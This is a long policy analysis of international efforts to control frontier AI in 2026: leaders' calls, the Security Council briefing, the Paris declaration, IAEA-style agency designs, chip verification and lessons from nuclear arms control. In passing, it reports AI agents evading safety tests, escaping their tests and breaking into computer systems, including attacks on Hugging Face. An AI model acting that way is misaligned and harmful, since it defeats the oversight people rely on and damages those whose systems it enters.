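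Norway and Finland collected signatures for a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland posted on 21 September 2026. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. When the Dutch government published it the next day, it listed 21 countries. The signers wanted companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

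These leaders went further than those at Bletchley, but they called for rules without adopting any. The countries that build most frontier AI were also missing. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

### The Security Council on 23 September

France held the Council's presidency and called a meeting on the risks of frontier AI. Four people briefed the ministers, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests.

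| Briefer | Role | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientist; co-chair of the UN panel | A common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common safety tests |
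| Clément Delangue | Head of Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents do; more open-source AI |

Bengio, the only one of the four who did not run an AI company, made the most demanding request. He asked for a licensing system for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Developers would need permission in advance. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, but someone would still have to judge that evidence. Amodei's proposed ban would be easy to accept, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids biological weapons. The ban would add more if it included the verification that the convention lacks.

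Unlike the others, Delangue worried most that only a few companies or countries would have powerful AI. He also warned against frightening stories about AI, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his own company. He proposed wider use of open-source models, which is difficult to combine with licensing because a regulator cannot easily recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The United States opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in a speech that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026), and had proposed its own world organisation for AI cooperation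 in July 2025. China's position sounds closer to the researchers' requests, but supporting governance in general commits a country to very little, and China had not joined the leaders' call.

### The American and Chinese channel

Three days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

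Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China's one-page statement was light on details. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the channel without explaining what would count as an incident. The definition matters because a government might report an AI system that attacked a foreign hospital but not one that escaped its tests and did no damage.

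Such a channel does not require either side to admit inspectors or slow its work, which helps explain why Washington could accept it while rejecting global governance. Its usefulness depends on whether each government knows what its companies are doing.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris to sign a declaration. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not listed. Only five of the nine countries had joined the September call.

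The wording changed because companies were signatories. In September the leaders had asked for mandatory testing before release, whereas in Paris the developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. A company that already let outsiders test its models could therefore sign without changing anything.

Other promises were more specific. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting the models down, including during training and internal use, before anyone outside the company can see them. The shutdown promise covers only models within a developer's control, not copies that other people have downloaded. The signatories also agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

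The declaration sets no deadlines, no penalties and no thresholds at which development must stop. The signatories committed themselves to sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warning. They were vaguer about how they would do this, saying only that they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

### The proposals of late November

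Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press countries to meet the deadline. One candidate to succeed him had already called for AI regulation akin to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A Secretary-General can press for such a system, but only governments can create it. The United States and China can also veto candidates for the job, because the Security Council recommends who gets it.

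Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement on AI. In a speech on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because it includes both the United States and China. But it normally works by consensus, so Burnham will have to either win the support of an American government that has just rejected global governance or settle for a text mild enough for it to sign.

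| Date in 2026 | Text or arrangement | Status in early December | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-22 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Signed; asks for rules but creates none | Neither signed |
| 26 September | Incident channel and AI dialogue | Agreed by the two governments | Both |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Signed; voluntary | Neither signed |
| 23 November | Guterres's framework | Proposed, with a target of one year | No commitment |
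| 30 November | Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | No commitment |

### Where the researchers' influence shows

Governments' own statements are the best evidence that the campaigns influenced them. The leaders who signed the September call said they did so partly because "leading scientists and executives" were warning about the pace of development. The signatories in Paris said their text built on that call and the Security Council meeting. Bengio also formally advises governments through the UN panel and the report that followed Bletchley.

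The same leaders also cited AI systems that had evaded safety tests and broken into real computer systems, so scientists were not the only cause. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the alarm at the General Assembly to both these incidents and warnings from company insiders. Researchers had been giving similar warnings since 2023, but governments asked for mandatory testing only after the incidents of 2026. The incidents probably made leaders willing to ask for safeguards, with the warnings shaping what they asked for.

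The Security Council briefing at which Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for better reporting of AI incidents cannot have started the talks on the US-China incident channel, which the two countries announced three days later. Borenstein and Peltz note that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said before Xi's visit that the two countries were discussing a "notification mechanism". Earlier meetings between scientists may have made the idea familiar to officials, but this is a presumption.

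The whistleblower channels in the Paris Call resemble what the employees requested in 2024, and the declaration's mention of reporting lines that protect "internal researchers" fits the disputes of that autumn, but no published record shows who proposed either passage. Campaigners may also overstate their part. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that a plan from their own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, informed the UN report that led to the scientific panel. The plan did propose such a panel beforehand, but that does not prove it influenced the outcome.

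The researchers' most demanding requests have had the least success. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call includes a pause, a licensing system or a prohibition on superintelligence. The 2025 call for red lines asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, governments had not begun to negotiate one.

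## Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

Like OpenAI's leaders, researchers have seen the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Their proposals differ mainly in who may build the most advanced systems. Any such agency would need something to count, as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium, and under most of the proposals it would count AI chips.

### What an agency could count

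AI developers need algorithms, data and compute, the processing power that chips supply. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that algorithms and data are easy to copy or steal. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the nuclear trade less concentrated than the AI supply chain. Each dual-use item that the main nuclear exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

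A rough calculation shows how many chips matter. Several governments have used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the point at which a training run deserves extra scrutiny. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. So:

- 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day
- 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

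That is 29,000 chips running for 100 days and drawing about 20 megawatts. Inspectors could tolerate losing track of a few hundred chips. By contrast, the eight kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA uses as its threshold would fit in a half-litre jug.

The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that it halves every six months for image-recognition models. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly that fast. If the compute needed for frontier models also halved every six months, in three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 1/64 of the compute, or about 450 chips running for 100 days. The agency would have to keep lowering its compute limit and tracking smaller groups of chips.

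Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material because they emit no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues note in a 2024 study that Hatz summarises. An inspector who finds a chip must still learn what it is computing, since the same chip can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. But chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that cannot buy new ones gradually falls behind.

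The most important difference from nuclear technology is that a trained model can be copied. It consists of weights, billions of numbers stored in a file, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after a developer has published them, can use the model without the expense of training it. The closest nuclear equivalent is a stolen bomb design, but the thief would still have to make the fuel. Accounting for chips can therefore delay the training of a dangerous model, but it can do little about one that has already spread.

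| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Production requires large, specialised plants | Few companies can make them | None once copies are public |
| Detection | Radiation; particles left on surfaces | No radiation; large data centres use a lot of power | Very difficult |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires a chip factory | Quick and cheap |
| Useful life | Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years | A few years at the frontier | The file does not wear out |

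According to Vermeer, a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests following the governance of genetic engineering instead. A new AI model could move from the first category to the second within a few years.

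### An inspecting agency

Belfield's plan starts with national rules under which companies would notify their government before a large training run, and might later need its approval. They would also report large data centres and let independent testers examine their models. An International AI Agency would make the national rules consistent and check that governments enforced them, eventually by inspecting data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, a dual mission like the one Law and Ho discuss for the IAEA.

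A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency. Each advanced chip would have its own identity in a register, auditors would make random checks, and countries that broke the agency's rules could not import more chips. This would be a stronger penalty than the IAEA's power to withdraw its help, because a country would have few other places to buy chips. But the penalty works only on importers. The agency would therefore have little power over the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips and build many of the most advanced models.

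Emery-Xu and colleagues call this type of scheme "verifiable limits" and doubt that the major powers would accept it. They found no clear case of such powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The United States and Britain could give up biological weapons, for example, because they had nuclear ones.

The American and Soviet missile treaties look like an exception, since each side let the other's inspectors count its weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that extra warheads were of little use once both countries could survive an attack and retaliate. This is reasonable, but it makes their rule hard to test, because one can say the same of almost any weapon that governments agreed to limit.

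They also list what a government would want to know before signing: how soon inspectors would notice cheating, how soon the cheating country would gain an advantage, whether anyone could stop it in between, how each country would stand if the agreement collapsed, and how to move from the present situation to the agreed one. The Baruch Plan's staging would have left the Soviet Union in a poor position after a collapse.

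### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A single international body would control the most advanced AI development, and states and companies would give up the means of doing it alone. The body might run the supply chain for advanced chips, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have run the uranium mines. Others could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could build the most powerful systems without the body.

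Emery-Xu and colleagues reason much as the consultants did in 1946. They expect a monopoly to need less intrusive inspection than a system of limits, because inspectors would not have to decide whether each training run is legal. Any large group of chips outside the body's control would be a violation, whatever its owner was doing. If AI development favours size, a body with the combined resources of several powers might also get so far ahead that nobody would find it worthwhile to compete, an advantage that a monopoly on atomic energy lacked.

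The consultants worried that a country might seize the Authority's plants, and an AI monopoly would have the same problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that training runs might require digital keys from several major powers, or that the body might put its data centres where any of those powers could destroy them. Neither measure would recover stolen weights, which a government could copy before anyone attacked the data centres. The 1946 plan was supposed to give other countries a year's warning, but they might have no warning if a government copied a model.

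An AI monopoly would also concentrate great power in one organisation, and a group of states might take control of it and exclude the rest. Creating the monopoly would require the United States and China to hand over some of their companies' most valuable work. Baruch had an easier task in this respect, because the American government already owned the large atomic plants in 1946.

### NPT+ and Chips for Peace

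Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a looser arrangement, NPT+, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few major powers would keep advanced AI, prevent its spread to other countries, and agree on norms for its use. They would compensate the other countries, perhaps by letting them use models over the internet while the weights stayed on the owner's computers.

Export controls have the strongest precedent of the international designs. They appeal to major powers because they preserve those powers' lead. They also need less inspection, since tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than finding out what happens inside a data centre. The United States has already restricted chip exports to China without a treaty.

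Emery-Xu and colleagues expect excluded countries to resent such an arrangement, companies to press for permission to sell to them, and powerful states to overlook violations by their friends. These pressures grow as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for instance, strict Western export controls gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. NPT+ would also leave the leading developers free to continue their work. It would help if the main danger were AI in the hands of terrorists or small states, but would do much less about a race between American and Chinese laboratories.

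"Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024, adapts the bargain behind Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. In Hatz's summary, participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together deny essential inputs to countries that did not join.

Under Atoms for Peace, suppliers often exported reactors before safeguards were ready, which is a reason for caution about sharing AI. Sharing it over the internet would be safer, because the supplier could cut off a user who broke the rules, but recipients would then depend on the supplier's goodwill. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that hardware controls might similarly give the Global South a system that it "can use but cannot govern". A seat on the governing board would help recipients a little. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, international security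 bodies have often given powerful countries fixed seats and reserved others for different regions.

### What arms control suggests about verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how well inspectors had checked compliance with three kinds of agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems failed, most notably the older IAEA safeguards that concentrated on declared plants.

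The record is encouraging but limited. It omits any undiscovered violations, and a country that plans to cheat may refuse the strongest form of inspection.

Baker compared the likely obstacles to an AI treaty with those that nuclear negotiators had overcome. AI companies would fear exposing their secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties would be manageable if people prepared. Engineers would need an affordable way to check how someone had used a chip without exposing private data or software. Governments would need to set up a limited system early, with powers they could later extend. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for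 example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

The study covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips and leaves open whether states would want a treaty. Baker also thought governments were less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

More recent work supports the comparison but suggests that oversight would be a larger task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds real parallels between chips and nuclear material, since both are dual-use, expensive to produce, countable and dependent on a few suppliers. But it warns that some companies run chips on their own premises, where no outside provider could report on them.

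Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further than Baker. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains a draft agreement to halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available. They present it as a long-term goal and do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

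A lasting halt would have to cover research too, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to verify compliance. Its suggestions include securing algorithms and data, and preventing the development of AI systems that could automate the forbidden research. This is a harder problem than the one the consultants faced in 1946, when they could leave most physics unrestricted because knowledge was useless for a bomb without fuel.

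### Objections and replies

Private companies build most frontier AI, and critics doubt that an agreement among states could control them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, also argues that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists in government programmes were, which may distort their advice. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that companies are easier to bind than states, because states often break treaties while a company has to obey the law wherever it does business. Even places that lag in AI can fine Google billions of dollars. This advantage may not last, since governments will probably want more control over AI as its military value grows.

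Speed is a more serious problem. McNamara estimates that the NPT took about 25 years to negotiate and implement, and Belfield expects the AI institutions to take "years or decades". Both Belfield and Baker recommend starting with small steps. Nuclear inspection grew that way, but governments can reverse small steps. In September 2024, Belfield counted an American executive order on frontier AI among the steps already taken. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That May, the Commerce Department rescinded a rule on chip exports two days before it would have taken effect. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

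Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Several scholars in Hatz's review contrast this with the world's reaction to Hiroshima. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a shared fear of the bomb did not produce an agreement in 1946, and AI incidents alarmed many governments in 2026. A narrow agreement would also require less consensus. Hatz describes proposals to limit only the military uses of AI that all sides want to limit and inspectors can check.

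Countries would give up more economically by restraining AI than they did by forgoing nuclear weapons. A country without a bomb can still have nuclear power, or generate its electricity in other ways. AI has uses throughout the economy, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ would be difficult or impossible if advanced AI needed only the chips that ordinary businesses depend on. The best reply is to control only the largest training runs. Belfield expected only a few companies to attempt such runs, once or twice a year each. The reply becomes weaker as smaller runs produce more capable models.

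Another difficulty is that AI may never reach a plateau like the one that made nuclear limits possible, where more weapons add little. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old weapon matters, whereas the strategic value of AI is continuous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think a plateau is still possible. If researchers learned to make one class of powerful systems reliably safe, developers might see little reason to take risks for a slightly better one. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose 2025 proposal Hatz summarises, instead expect rivals to threaten one another's AI infrastructure to deter attempts at dominance. Neither outcome is assured, and such threats could lead to war.

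The lack of a plateau would affect some designs more than others. NPT+ is the easiest to set up, but it would be enough only if the incentive to take risks declined. Verifiable limits and a monopoly could in principle work without a plateau, but they require far more from the major powers.

### Plans that lock in a lead

Any of these designs would probably need China's agreement to work for long. In a 2025 RAND study that Hatz reports, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They argue that a rival today will likewise see an AI plan as unfair if it locks in another country's technological lead. In their view, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons. They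 think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

The warning is sound, although the history only partly fits it. Stalin would probably have rejected a fairer offer too, and most countries accepted the NPT even though it locked in the nuclear powers' lead. Boudreaux and colleagues' rule therefore applies best to a rival that expects to catch up, as China does today.

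Belfield's plan does badly by this standard. It builds on American chip controls and includes a joint AI project of the United States and its allies, which would seek agreements with adversaries only in the last of five phases. China would have to accept the American lead before learning the terms. It would also have a strong reason to make its own advanced chips, which would weaken the controls the plan depends on.

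Shared control would look fairer, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other keys to a third party's computers than to their own. They also expect that a country would accept limits more readily while it is unsure of winning the race. This favours negotiating early, as Bohr's argument did in 1944.

### How useful the comparison is

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress the model's limits, and many express doubt that copying a single institution would work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, predicts that several institutions with different tasks will emerge.

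Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even though the two are not closely alike. The comparison provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry over AI, and it shows what to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because officials once seriously considered giving an international body control of atomic energy.

This is partly persuasive, since learning why a nuclear method would fail for AI is worthwhile. But if a failed comparison also counts as a lesson, it is hard to see what could show that the comparison was a mistake. Hatz's selection also favours people who find nuclear history helpful, because it left out works that made no recommendations for AI. Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

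Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* uses the small number of nuclear states as a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies inevitably spread, a common argument against trying to control AI. It is a good counterexample, though nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because plutonium, unlike software, cannot be copied.

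## Lessons drawn for scientists who advocate regulation, tested against the cases

The table compares eleven attempts by scientists, from 1939 to 2026, to restrain a dangerous technology.

| Case | Access to decision-makers | Unity among scientists | Worked-out plan | Visible demonstration of danger | Contact with the rival's scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's embargo, 1939-40 | Little; aimed at colleagues and journals | Joliot's team refused | Yes, for holding back papers | None | None with German physicists | Failed in 1939; worked inside the United States from 1940 |
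| Bohr's approaches, 1944 | Met Churchill and Roosevelt | Acted alone | Principles only | None yet | Friends among Soviet physicists, but no talks | Rejection |
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | Through superiors only | Oppenheimer's panel disagreed | Outline | None in public | None | Atomic attacks on two cities |
| Civilian control, 1945-46 | Congress and the press | Senior scientists backed the other bill | McMahon's bill | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Not needed | Civilian commission, strict secrecy |
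| International control, 1946 | Good until Baruch's appointment | Broad | Very detailed | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | In a UN committee | No treaty |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949-50 | Official advisers | Split | Renunciation or a pledge | None of the new weapon | None | Truman overruled the advisers |
| Test ban, 1957-63 | Presidents' advisers | Split | Detailed, mainly for underground tests | Fallout | Geneva talks and Pugwash | Ban on all but underground tests |
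| Biological weapons, 1963-72 | Meselson knew Kissinger | Thousands signed a related petition | Renunciation | None from germ weapons | No known part in the US decision | US renunciation; treaty without inspectors |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974-76 | Public funders | Broad, with some dissent | Containment rules | None | International meeting | Pause, then guidelines |
| Mirror life, 2024-26 | Funders and UN bodies | Broad, except on the earlier steps | Partial | None | Chinese scientists took part | No known projects; US federal funding ban |
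| AI, 2023-26 | Heads of government, Security Council | Split | Several | AI agents that escaped their tests | Meetings with Chinese scientists | Voluntary declarations |

No single factor explains the outcomes in these cases. Hiroshima clearly demonstrated the danger of nuclear weapons, but no treaty establishing international control followed, whereas biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments before anyone had been hurt.

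Most of the existing advice comes from the atomic cases. Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from them. A shock can turn a radical proposal into official policy. Its supporters will have different motives, and the backing of "realists", who think first of national power, may be crucial. Secrecy and public opinion will shape the debate. Technical experts have real influence, though their opponents may call them naive. Officials will mostly improvise, a workable agreement will be hard to reach, and trying to cooperate is itself risky.

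### Start early

Bohr argued in 1944 that an approach to the Soviet Union would look friendly only if it came before the bomb was ready. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this approach would have given little away, since Soviet spies already had the latest American secrets (*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022). He also cites the spying as a reason to start AI safety research early. Important ideas from the British and American projects leaked within roughly two months to two years. If AI secrets leak as fast, a developer that puts off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system will have rivals close behind and almost no time to do it.

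The biologists' record supports starting early. In 1974 and 2024 they acted when few laboratories could do the work and companies had invested little in it. But early warnings come with little evidence. Szilard could not persuade Joliot in 1939, and it took the incidents of 2026 to get governments to act on AI.

Scientists may therefore have to wait for a shock before anyone acts, but they can have their proposals ready. Hardly anyone had proposals ready in 1945, because secrecy had kept the subject from most people who might have worked on it. Acheson's committee appointed its consultants on 23 January 1946, about three weeks before the Canadian spy scandal broke.

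### Bring a plan as well as a warning

In September 1945, shortly before he retired, Henry Stimson urged the cabinet to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union on the bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his memorandum was so unclear that some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the weapon. His proposed "covenant" had no safeguards or penalties. Zaidi and Dafoe want technical experts to play a central part in drafting such proposals.

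Experts had that role in 1946 and produced the most thorough plan of the eleven cases, but it failed. The monitoring network that scientists designed at Geneva in 1958 was also detailed, and nobody built it. Meselson's case against biological weapons needed no such system, because the United States could give up its own weapons without waiting for other countries.

A plan helps most when somebody in authority already wants to act. The NIH, for example, turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines within sixteen months. Scientists also need to stay involved after they hand over a plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch's appointment caught the atomic scientists unprepared and that they never developed an effective response.

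### Combine inside access with public pressure

Zaidi and Dafoe advise scientists to run publicity campaigns and recruit well-known supporters, although they think the opinions of officials and politicians mattered most. The fight over civilian control is the best example of public pressure and political support working together, since the campaign needed Vandenberg in the Senate as well as its letters and telegrams. Bohr and the opponents of the hydrogen bomb had access to leaders but no public support, so leaders could turn them down without political consequences. Meselson is the exception, because his private memoranda achieved more than his public petition.

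A coalition also needs people who do not share the scientists' reasons. Late in 1945, Secretary of State Byrnes shut some powerful and sceptical congressmen out of his atomic diplomacy, and they undermined it. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, because they are freer to be idealistic. But someone else then has to carry out the policy, as Guterres's successor will have to do with the AI framework Guterres proposed.

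Public pressure can hurt a negotiation too. It led Truman to commit the United States to international control before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Fear can also lead people to support threats instead of treaties. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell, who later drafted the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace.

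### Learn politics

The American diplomat George Kennan met members of the scientists' movement in the summer of 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting at which Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should study the political landscape and find allies, which may do more good than a little extra research.

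Kennan had a point. Many of the scientists assumed that a danger to every country would bring governments together, and Stalin did not see it that way. But officials misjudged Stalin too. Stimson hoped for a time to trade atomic information for liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union. The Chicago scientists also predicted when the Soviets would have a bomb far more accurately than Groves did. Political experience did not guarantee success either. Bush and Conant knew Washington much better than the young physicists in the federation's office, but they also failed to get international control.

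A separate criticism is that scientists claimed an authority they did not have. Drueding finds that the movement claimed expertise in everything nuclear, including politics, and was unable or unwilling to keep to established facts when critics asked it to. Drueding defends this by drawing on Bruno Latour, a philosopher of science who rejected any sharp division between nature and society. The defence is partly right, because deciding how much inspection is enough requires both some knowledge of physics and a judgment about the other government. But physicists have no special skill at making that judgment. By 1965 Oppenheimer regretted "the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man".

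Under anti-communist pressure, the movement later told members in memos to separate their political opinions from scientific fact. The rule was sensible, though fear was a bad reason for adopting it. With the two separated, listeners could have given more weight to the scientists' forecasts of a Soviet bomb than to their hopes for Soviet cooperation.

### Do not rest a plan on an unproven technical remedy

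This warning comes from denaturing, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a speculative fix whose failure the consultants of 1946 could plausibly have foreseen. Denaturing was tempting because a technology is much easier to control when its dangerous uses can be cleanly separated from its useful ones.

Some technical remedies do work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Each side's experts could test the measuring instrument for themselves. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, know of no comparable way to check whether an AI model would make a catastrophic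 decision in a crisis.

The paper itself proposes limiting the compute used for military AI. The proposal depends on a guess that danger rises with compute more reliably in military systems than in AI generally, and the paper calls for researchers to test this first. It is right to test such a guess before relying on it, which the consultants of 1946 did not do with denaturing.

### Expect secrecy to weaken critics

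The atomic cases support this lesson more strongly than any other. Groves could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the public trusted his forecasts because it assumed he had the most secret information. Even the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that he kept intelligence from them.

The same secrecy did much less to stop the Soviet Union. Ord cites an estimate that its spies collected about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. Some of the precautions also gave information away. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing and worked out that the Americans must be pursuing a bomb. Later they compared two editions of Smyth's official account and saw that the newer one omitted a sentence about "reactor poisoning", in which some products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor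 down. They inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

Publishing a secret could also do less harm than expected. Ord finds that the countries that could have gained most from the 1940 Berkeley paper on neptunium, the element before plutonium, did not notice it. The Soviets found the paper three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium.

Secrecy can support restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe mention that it protected Nixon's cooperative approach to China from a hostile public, and Meselson benefited from working in private. Secrecy becomes a problem when the people running a programme also decide who may know enough to criticise it. A company can do this with confidentiality rules, which is why the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals matters beyond the three people involved.

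### Check whether there is a race

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, warns scientists that a race may exist only in their own side's estimates. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against a full-scale effort by June 1942, three months before Groves took charge of the project. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A secret 1961 estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks these mistakes may have brought the bomb forward by a decade and the missile build-up by five years.

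Belfield advises scientists to demand good evidence of a rival's programme before supporting a crash programme, to be careful when that evidence is secret, and to remember that a crash programme cannot succeed without them.

Readers of the essay objected that this was hindsight, and Belfield agreed that joining the project had been defensible at the time. Ord also considers it reasonable, given what the Allies knew. The Allies' lack of effort to learn about the German programme is harder to defend. Ord is puzzled that they did almost no spying on it until after the Normandy landings, although fear of it was a main reason for their own programme. When the evidence arrived late in 1944, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned over it. Belfield adds that a threat of deportation kept Rotblat from telling colleagues why he had left.

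Another reader pointed out that Belfield's two main cases both involve overestimating an enemy, whereas Groves underestimated the Soviet Union. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not try to establish which error is more common. The essay therefore supports spending money to find out what a rival is doing, and good information would have corrected Groves as well. It gives no reason to assume that the rival is doing nothing.

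### Involve the rival's scientists

Fujimoto and Benz present Pugwash as a model and want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research. They suggest networks of experts that also include military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders.

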